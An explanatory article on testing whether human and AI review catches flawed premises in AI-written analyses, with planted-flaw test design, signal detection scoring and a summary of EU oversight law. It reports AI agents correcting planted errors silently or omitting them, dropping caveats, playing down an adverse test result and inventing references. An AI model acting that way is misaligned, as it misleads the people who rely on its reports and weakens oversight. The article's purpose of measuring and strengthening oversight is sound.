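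After doing their own research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for any part of an answer made people trust its conclusion. An accountant who confirms the shop's order counts could likewise become more confident that the emails worked.

Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers and were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the answers, but two others scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small to show that independent research is better, but it does show that people can match this level of accuracy without the AI's answer, and a judgement made without it is more useful as a second opinion.

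For the July campaign, the owner could show the accountant the sales records, ask how many orders the emails brought in, and share the AI's report only after getting an answer. If the accountant says 20 and the AI says 300, the owner knows the difference needs explaining. The accountant can explain it by pointing to last July's orders, which the owner can check.

### Asking an AI to review an AI

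The cheapest second reviewer is the model that wrote the analysis, but asking it "Are you sure?" in the same conversation has a poor record. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites earlier research in which models became less accurate when they tried to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback.

Song compared several kinds of AI review using 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), most of them written to look finished, with 150 planted errors in total. Reviews done in a fresh session, without the conversation that produced the work, scored 28.6%, while reviews done in the same session scored 27.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The score rises when a review finds planted errors and falls when it raises other complaints.

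A single review by GPT-5.4, a strong model from a different developer, was not significantly better than the fresh-session review either. But the two reviews found partly different errors, and together they found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh-session reviews by the original model. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from combining different models. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

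The records for the original model are also less reliable than those for the others. Song excluded one set of reviews of doubtful origin and could not verify that the rest were unedited model output.

Pairing AI reviewers from different developers may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge the same true and false claims, and used probes to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models still accepted 8.9% of the false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another type of probe, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of particular models mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

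Better models may also share more of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or underlying design. Polling many models may not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.

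A non-expert can expose some shared errors by asking about a claim and its opposite separately. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of claiming that 61 is smaller than 72 and then that it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, and the non-expert doesn't need to know which. The owner could ask in one session whether the table supports treating June as an ordinary July, and in another whether it supports the view that July is normally busier. If the AI said yes to both, its approval would mean little. But the test misses the error when a model confidently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the test exposed 30% to 78% of the errors that pairs of models shared in their written answers.

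### Giving the reviewer a duty

An AI reviewer can avoid an error without mentioning it. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, using systems where a senior agent turns material from people or other agents into a final answer. In one task, the agent played a judge in real US Supreme Court cases. The researchers planted a false statement in one side's arguments, such as a wrong account of the lower court's decision, and left the official record correct.

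Across eight models, the agents repeated the false statement as fact in only 2.9% of rulings. But with ordinary instructions, they named and corrected the error in just 9%. In most of the remaining rulings, they gave the true fact without pointing out the mistake, or left the matter out. When the instructions listed the judge's duties, including weighing arguments against the evidence in the record, the correction rate rose to 25%. Claude Opus 5's rate rose from 53% to 84%, while two models did not improve.

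A second AI could similarly write a good new analysis of the July campaign without saying that the original relied on a bad comparison. The owner would then have two reports with different answers and no explanation of why they differ. The instructions in this experiment did not directly tell the agents to list every error, so a workflow might do better by requiring the second AI to include a line such as "The first report assumes that July would have matched June, and last year's orders contradict this."

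Stating duties had a drawback in another task, where agents decided whether to accept scientific papers for a conference. It made them less likely to follow the majority of reviews when those reviews were vague and disagreed with the paper's historical outcome (28% of decisions, down from 48%), but also when they gave specific arguments and matched that outcome (91%, down from 99%).

Senior agents also dropped caveats when they summarised evidence given to a parliamentary inquiry. They left out both of a witness's stated limitations for 47% of the claims they cited, and for 33% when the instructions listed their duties. These rates are uncertain because people who labelled a sample of the summaries disagreed widely about what counted as dropping a limitation. Even so, a workflow should attach the assumption list to the final report instead of relying on a summarising agent to carry it over.

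### When a detailed record causes false alarms

AI agents often attach a *procedural trace*, an account of the steps they claim to have taken. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had five AI models review restaurant recommendations and found a different problem from the one you might expect, which is that a long, confident trace would persuade a reviewer to approve bad work. Each recommended restaurant had to meet several requirements, such as good food at a low price, and the wrong recommendations broke exactly one of them. The reviewers could see customer comments, which always included one that revealed the violation.

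The reviewers caught nearly all the wrong recommendations regardless of what the trace contained. But they also rejected more of the correct ones, on average 39% with no trace and 60% with a detailed one. The three open-weight models accounted for most of the increase. One of them, Qwen3-Next-80B, rejected 58% without a trace and 96% with the most elaborate one. Two Claude models changed much less, and their increases could be due to chance.

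In about 60% of the false alarms, the reviewer's objection was that a comment did not make clear which restaurant it described. Labelling each comment with the restaurant's name eliminated that objection and cut Qwen's false alarm rate from 96% to 65%. In the remaining false alarms, reviewers often treated a requirement as broken because no comment confirmed it, much as the premise checkers in Wang and colleagues' study rejected whatever they could not prove.

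Qwen's stated confidence would not help a non-expert spot these false alarms. It averaged about 94 out of 100 when Qwen wrongly rejected a recommendation and about 95 when it rightly accepted one.

Chen and colleagues suggest shortening or removing the trace before the review. For data analysis, it makes sense to keep the calculation and remove the assurances. "1,300 orders in July minus 1,000 in June" shows the reviewer what the first AI compared, while "I carefully verified the campaign's effect" gives them nothing to test. The experiment provides little evidence on whether assurances help hide an unstated premise, because the evidence against each wrong recommendation was always visible.

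### Experts at fixed points

An expert can approve a few important decisions during an analysis instead of reading the whole thing at the end. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested this with AI agents that conducted social science studies. A human researcher had to approve the work at three *gates*: the choice of research question, the method for separating cause from coincidence, and the decision to publish. The gated system also used fixed code to prepare the data and run the statistics, while in the comparison system the AI wrote that code.

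Three experts then graded 100 runs of each system. They found serious failures in 72% of the runs without gates and 16% of the runs with them. The gap was widest for an unfamiliar dataset, population registers from Qing-dynasty China, where the failure rates were 88% and 16%.

In these figures, a run that the researcher stopped at a gate counts as a success. That is reasonable if the aim is to keep bad findings from being published, but it means that the 84 gated runs without a failure include some that the researcher rejected. Of the 100 gated runs, 35 lacked a credible way to establish cause. Only 16 runs counted as failures, so by the paper's definitions the researcher must have withheld approval from at least 19 of the 35. The graders were not told which system had produced each run, but a record that ended with a human refusal would have revealed that the run was gated.

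A smaller experiment separated the gates from the fixed code, with 20 runs in each condition.

| Failure rate | With human gates | Without human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the AI | 45% | 70% |

Both seem to help, though each figure is approximate because there were so few runs. A builder who cannot afford an expert could still use fixed code for common calculations.

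One of the stopped studies resembles the July report. The AI tested whether a rural health insurance scheme in China had reduced inflammation by comparing rural and urban residents before and after the scheme began. This comparison assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the scheme. A standard test showed that they were already diverging before it started. The research question had passed the first gate, and the AI played down the test result in its early drafts. The human researcher refused to approve the study at the last gate.

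Among the gated system's 16 failures, the graders' main objection was an unconvincing claim about cause in five, a question the data could not answer in four, made-up references or facts in three, a mismatch between results and text in three, and a data-handling error in one. Made-up references had been the main problem in 21 of the runs without gates, so the gated system caught or prevented most of them.

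The study did not measure how long the human researcher spent at each gate, or whether another researcher would have made the same decisions. It therefore gives little idea of how much human effort the reduction in failures requires. For the July campaign, a short gate could come before the calculation, when the assistant proposes what to compare July with. An expert could reject June as the comparison in a minute, before seeing an attractive $1,000 gain.

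### Which cases to send to an expert

Few people can afford an expert for every analysis, and non-experts cannot reliably pick out the risky ones by reading them. Sending an expert only the cases where the AI is unsure may not improve accuracy either. Shi and colleagues tested rules of this kind for choosing between a person's answer and the AI's. Across 260 combinations of question sets, confidence measures and types of help, even the best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than using only the person's answers or only the AI's, whichever were more accurate.

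Using an AI's confidence to decide whether to keep its answer fails when the AI is confidently wrong. On some unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times it was asked. People had the right answer to 39 of these, but a rule based on the AI's consistency kept Sonnet's wrong answers. Having another AI read each question and decide who should answer it did no better overall.

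A user can instead decide by what is at stake. Suppose an expert charges $150 to look at a report and catches half of all flawed premises. If a flawed report would lead to a loss of $1,800, the review pays for itself when the chance of a flaw is above 150 ÷ (0.5 × 1,800), or about 17%. If the loss would be $20,000, it pays when the chance is above 1.5%. The owner doesn't have to find the flaw to use this rule, and for a large enough decision does not need a precise estimate of the chance either. (The calculation leaves out the cost of sound reports that the expert wrongly rejects.)

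The type of analysis can also help a company decide when to involve an expert. Claims about causes were the hardest part of Zhu and colleagues' studies, even with expert gates, and predictions made without a record of past outcomes led to the circular models in the staff-turnover study. A company could require expert review of any analysis of either kind that will affect spending or staff. Employees can apply this rule by looking at the question, without judging the answer.

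Disagreement between independent reviewers can identify further cases for expert review. With the error rates in Gorbett and colleagues' example (10% and 5%), disagreement would reveal 90% of the more accurate reviewer's errors if the two reviewers' errors were unrelated, but none if they overlapped as much as possible. Agreement is therefore a poor reason to skip expert review of an expensive decision. It also makes sense to send the expert a few randomly chosen reports that passed every other check, because no rule based on confidence or disagreement will detect a flaw that everyone missed.

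### What EU law asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The shop's sales report would not normally count as high-risk, but a staff-turnover model might if an employer used it to decide on promotions or dismissals.

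The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Organisations should check which timetable is in force before relying on these dates.

Telling overseers about automation bias is unlikely to be enough, since participants in Recchia and colleagues' study trusted wrong answers even though they knew the AI made mistakes. The requirements for competence and authority may matter more, because an overseer who can't test a premise, or can't stop a project that depends on it, adds little beyond formal approval.

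## Testing whether a workflow catches flawed premises

An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that overseers have had training and have the power to stop a project. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts such checklists with experiments that measure whether oversight works, which take more expertise to run. A team that adds a premise check, an assumption list or a second reviewer can likewise confirm that the step is in place or measure whether it works. Any of these steps can seem sensible and still miss most flawed premises. The team can measure this by planting flawed premises in realistic analyses and counting how many its users catch.

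### Running a planted-flaw test

1. **Collect real tasks.** Take requests that users have actually made, along with the data, and have an expert confirm a sound analysis of each.
2. **Make a flawed version of each task.** Introduce one flawed premise and change nothing else.
3. **Assign the versions at random.** Each participant sees a task only once, in either its sound or its flawed version.
4. **Keep the conditions normal.** Recruit the people who will use the system, and give them their usual interface, time and sources of help.
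5. **Record the decision, then ask for the reasons.** Asking about assumptions before the decision would add a premise check to the workflow.
6. **Score three things:** catches, false alarms and what each person did next.

The tasks should cover all three ways a flawed premise can get into an analysis. The invented pairs below change only the data or how the AI uses the data.

| Route | Flawed version | Sound version | What counts as a catch |
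|---|---|---|---|
| The user's question | "Why did returns rise after we changed the packaging?" The records show that returns fell. | The same question, but the records show a rise. | Pointing out that returns fell |
| An AI-supplied assumption | The July report, with last year's orders rising from 1,000 in June to 1,280 in July | The same report, with 1,000 orders in both months last year | Objecting to June as the comparison |
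| Data that cannot answer the question | A staff-turnover model trained on a label that the AI made up | A model trained on real departure dates | Asking how the model knows who left |

The July report reads the same in both versions, so its wording can't reveal the flaw. The flaw is also an omission. Before using a flaw like this, the tester should run the workflow's automatic checks to confirm that they don't detect it.

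Participants can all review the same saved report, or they can work with the AI live. A saved report isolates the reviewer's skill. A live session tests the whole workflow, but the AI may correct the premise before the user sees it, so the tester has to record which step caught the flaw. The AI's output also varies between runs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) treats this variation as a separate source of error, which a tester can estimate by running the same task many times.

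### Planting flaws that are worth finding

Inventing flaws that make a good test is hard. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The AI systems found the first batch too easily, so Litvak started deleting text as well as altering it. One deletion removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main outcome. The best system caught 71 of the final 100 errors. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions.

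*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) describes a more systematic method for making matched pairs. Its AI pipeline took a proposal for a machine learning experiment from a published paper and selected a flaw before editing the text. The median edit changed 2% of a proposal of about 1,050 words. Automatic checks rejected a pair if the edit made no difference to the experiment, if a reader could not detect the flaw from the material provided, or if the wording hinted at which version was flawed.

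Even so, when people with graduate training in the field reviewed a sample, the results implied that only about 86% of the pairs were valid. Invalid flaws distort the score, because a user who rightly accepts the analysis is counted as missing a flaw. If users catch half of the real flaws and accept every invalid one, a set that is 86% valid will show a catch rate of 43% instead of 50%. An expert who did not plant the flaws should therefore review each one before the test.

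The "sound" versions need review too. Litvak's original papers had problems of their own, and nobody checked whether the AI systems' other comments were right. Without that check, a tester cannot tell a false alarm from a real flaw.

The catch rate also depends on how hard the planted errors are to spot. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) graded its errors from subtle to blatant, and most systems caught more as the errors became more obvious. A tester can grade errors the same way and report a catch rate for each grade. Ebadian and colleagues instead removed pairs that a panel of models found easy. That helps separate strong reviewers from weak ones, but the resulting catch rate is a poor estimate of how reviewers would do on an ordinary mix of flaws.

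### Why accuracy, satisfaction and confidence mislead

When an AI is usually right, measuring overall accuracy favours people who accept whatever it produces. Suppose 10% of a shop's AI reports are flawed. An owner who accepts every report is right 90% of the time. An owner who checks the reports, catches 44% of the flawed ones and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones is right about 85% of the time. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a mathematical model in which people become more accurate by taking more advice from an AI that is better than they are, even if they get no better at recognising bad advice. In Shi and colleagues' study, accuracy barely changed even though people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors.

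Satisfaction partly reflects people's prior attitudes. In Ma and colleagues' staff-turnover study, participants who trusted AI more beforehand were more satisfied with it afterwards (correlation 0.53) and rated their own success more highly (0.45), but their notebooks were no more valid or complete. Confidence was no better a guide to how well people did, either in that study or in *Looks Fine to Me*. These ratings may help predict whether people will keep using a tool, but they can't replace counting the flawed premises people catch.

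### Separating skill from suspicion

A catch rate on its own rewards suspicion. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists developed to study how people tell a signal from noise, combines the two rates into a measure of how well someone tells flawed reports from sound ones:

*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. A reviewer who flags sound reports as often as flawed ones has a *d′* of 0.

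*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) provides figures for a worked example. The researchers asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Participants then saw an AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each score, and could revise their own. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points away on a five-point scale. They told participants that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had planted errors.

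The analysis covered 26 planted errors and 80 AI scores that were about right. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores, so

*d′* = *z*(0.44) − *z*(0.10) = −0.15 − (−1.28) = 1.13

The experts could therefore tell wrong scores from right ones fairly well, but far from perfectly. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, a *d′* of 1.13 means someone shown a wrong score and a right one would correctly identify the wrong score about 79% of the time. The researchers' own calculation from the agreement ratings gave 77%.

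The criterion measures how much evidence people want before they object. It equals minus half the sum of the two *z* values, which is 0.72 here. A positive value means people are reluctant to object. The table compares these experts with three invented groups.

| Reviewers | Catch rate | False alarm rate | *d′* | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in the teaching-video study | 44% | 10% | 1.13 | 0.72 |
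| More suspicious | 71% | 28% | 1.14 | 0.01 |
| Better at telling flawed from sound | 71% | 10% | 1.83 | 0.36 |
| Guessing | 44% | 44% | 0 | 0.15 |

A banner reading "AI makes mistakes" might move users from the first row to the second, while printing last July's orders beside the report might move them to the third. Both changes would raise the catch rate to 71%, but only the printed orders would help people tell flawed premises from sound ones. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues for this kind of analysis because accuracy and agreement with the AI do not show whether an interface has changed people's threshold for accepting evidence.

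More suspicion may still be worthwhile when a missed flaw does far more harm than a false alarm. A tester should therefore report the rates of missed flaws and false alarms alongside *d′*, and let the people who bear the consequences decide how suspicious to be.

The formula fails when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because *z* is then infinite. This happens often when there are few tasks. Peh and colleagues describe a standard correction that adds 0.5 to each number of flags and 1 to each number of reports. With this correction, someone who flags all five flawed reports and none of five sound ones has rates of 5.5 ÷ 6 (92%) and 0.5 ÷ 6 (8%), which give a *d′* of 2.77.

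### Scoring reasons and decisions

The tester should count a catch only if the user identifies the planted premise, in any wording. An objection like "But July is always busy" is enough, while rejecting the July report because the emails had an ugly font doesn't count.

AI can speed up grading, but a person has to check the scores. Ma and colleagues had a language model propose 160 scores for their participants' notebooks, and experts corrected 15 of them. Most of the corrections were to scores for model validity, where the AI grader sometimes missed the same circularity that participants had missed.

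Tests need to score noticing a flaw separately from acting on it. In the teaching-video study, experts revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% of cases where it was right. Dong and colleagues conclude that people often recognised a problem without changing their ratings.

But leaving a rating alone was often right. The experts had scored each video before seeing the AI's score, so someone who had given a video a 2 and rejected the AI's 5 had good reason to keep the 2. The harmful response, moving towards the planted score, occurred in 17% of the revised ratings on planted errors, which was roughly 11 of the 312 judgements.

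The shop owner has no earlier answer to return to. An owner who doubts the June comparison but books the second campaign anyway gains nothing from noticing the problem. The test should therefore end in a realistic decision, such as whether to repeat the campaign, and record whether the person proceeds, corrects the analysis, looks for more evidence or asks for help.

### Adding up the layers

Many workflows combine an automatic premise check with a human reviewer, and testing the two separately can make the combination look better than it is. In a hypothetical case, a company produces 1,000 analyses, of which 100 are flawed. The premise check catches 60 of the flawed ones but also flags 90 of the 900 sound ones, so only 40% of its 150 flags are correct.

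The check misses 40 flawed analyses, which then reach the user without a warning. The result depends on how many of those 40 the user catches.

| | User's misses unrelated to the check's | User tends to miss what the check missed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed analyses that the check misses | 40 | 40 |
| User's catch rate on those | 20% | 5% |
| Caught by the user | 8 | 2 |
| Flawed analyses that get through | 32 | 38 |

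A tester who found that the user catches 20% of all flawed analyses and multiplied the miss rates would predict 32 misses. The right-hand column is more likely if the same subtle flaws get past both the check and the user, or if users relax when the check flags nothing. To find out, the tester has to run the layers together and see what users do with the flaws that the check missed.

Both columns assume that users act on every correct flag. When 60% of flags are wrong, users may start dismissing them. If users dismissed a third of the correct flags, another 20 flawed analyses would get through.

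The share of flags that are right also depends on how common flaws are. A tester might make half of the analyses flawed to have more flaws to count. With the same catch and false alarm rates, 1,000 analyses would then produce 300 correct flags and 50 wrong ones, so 86% of flags would be right, compared with 40% in normal work. Users in that test would learn to trust the flags far more than they should in normal work. The tester should recalculate the share of correct flags using the best available estimate of how many real analyses are flawed.

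### How many judgements the test needs

The usual formula for estimating a rate *p* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *m*²

Estimating a catch rate near 20% to within 10 percentage points takes about 62 judgements of flawed analyses (3.84 × 0.16 ÷ 0.01). Estimating a false alarm rate near 10% to within five points takes about 139 more judgements, this time of sound analyses.

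The formula assumes the judgements are independent. If each person judges several flaws, careful people will catch many of them and careless people few, so each extra judgement adds less information. The tester can allow for this by multiplying *n* by 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, where *k* is the number of flaws each person judges and *r* is the correlation between results from the same person. With five flaws each and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.8. The test then needs about 112 judgements from 23 people, instead of 62 from 13.

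The test also has to include different kinds of flaws. Having 62 people judge the same July report would give a good estimate for that report but reveal little about how they would handle a circular model. Repair rates in *Looks Fine to Me* varied widely from task to task.

Comparing two workflows takes more people. A tester needs about 80 independent judgements of flawed analyses per workflow to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 20% to 40%, and about 290 per workflow for a rise from 20% to 30%.

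A small team can still learn something from a short test, particularly if the result is bad. If ten independent attempts catch nothing, the true catch rate is probably below 26%, by the method Peh and colleagues use for a similar problem. By the same calculation, a workflow that catches all ten planted flaws could still miss about a quarter of such flaws in the long run. The team would need 29 catches in a row to show that the workflow misses fewer than 10%.

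### People look harder when they know what to look for

Test instructions can greatly raise the catch rate. In *Phishing for the Truth*, 117 people managed 50 emails in a role-play, and only half knew that the study was about phishing, the use of fake emails to steal information. Those who knew took longer to decide and were better at telling fake emails from real ones. They were not just more suspicious of all emails, so measuring *d′* would not have removed the effect.

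In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 software developers review code that contained security flaws. Developers asked to focus on security were eight times as likely to find a flaw as those given no special instructions. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when it was tailored to the flaws in the code.

Testers should avoid telling participants to look for false assumptions. Before the test, participants can agree to help evaluate the workflow and be told that the AI sometimes makes mistakes. They can learn about the planted flaws afterwards. Telling a second group exactly what to look for can also be useful. If that group catches far more flaws than the first, users have the knowledge but aren't applying it, and a well-placed question may help. If it catches no more, reminders are unlikely to work, and the workflow needs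 someone who knows more.

### Planted flaws may not resemble natural ones

Airports have long used planted errors to keep security officers alert and to measure how many they detect. Many have a system that inserts images of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray scans of real luggage. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 officers at a European airport to rate 600 of these images. About 34% contained a visible artifact or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Officers at that airport detected 88% of the planted threats on average, but they may have caught some by recognising that the image was fake.

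A report with a planted flaw can contain clues that mark it as flawed, such as an oddly worded sentence or a figure that is too round. One way to check for them is to ask someone without the data to sort the flawed reports from the sound ones. If that person does better than chance, the text contains such clues.

Planted flaws can also be easier to catch because of how researchers choose them. Dong and colleagues excluded errors that required outside knowledge to recognise, so every planted error could be checked from the video. But the narration of one video contained a real mistake of the excluded kind, placing DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they first watched it, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge. A catch rate of 44% on checkable errors is therefore weak evidence of how often people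 would catch mistakes like this one, the kind non-experts face most often.

A company can have an expert examine a random sample of the reports users have accepted to find out how planted flaws compare with natural ones. The company can also use the expert's findings to estimate how common flawed premises are and to get ideas for new ones to plant.

### Testing again after launch

A test result applies to the model that produced it. Peh and colleagues argue that changing the model or its instructions creates a new version of the test, because a task the old model failed may be easy for the new one, and a small change in wording can alter a model's behavior. A company should therefore rerun the live tasks after each change. Saved reports can still be used to compare reviewers, but they may contain mistakes the current model no longer makes and lack mistakes it now makes.

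People may also become less careful after the first test, when they are new to the workflow and a large share of the reports are flawed. After some weeks of mostly sound reports, they may check less, as the research on rare targets suggests, or click through an assumption question that once made them stop. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* notes that nobody has settled how often organisations should re-evaluate oversight. A reasonable start is a follow-up test four to eight weeks after launch, with a few planted flaws spread through ordinary work.

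In the follow-up, unlike in a laboratory test, someone must keep track of every planted flaw and step in before anyone spends money or makes a decision about staff because of it. As soon as the user has decided, the system should reveal the flaw and supply the sound report. Each person will see only a few planted flaws, so the results are better suited to judging the workflow than to ranking employees.
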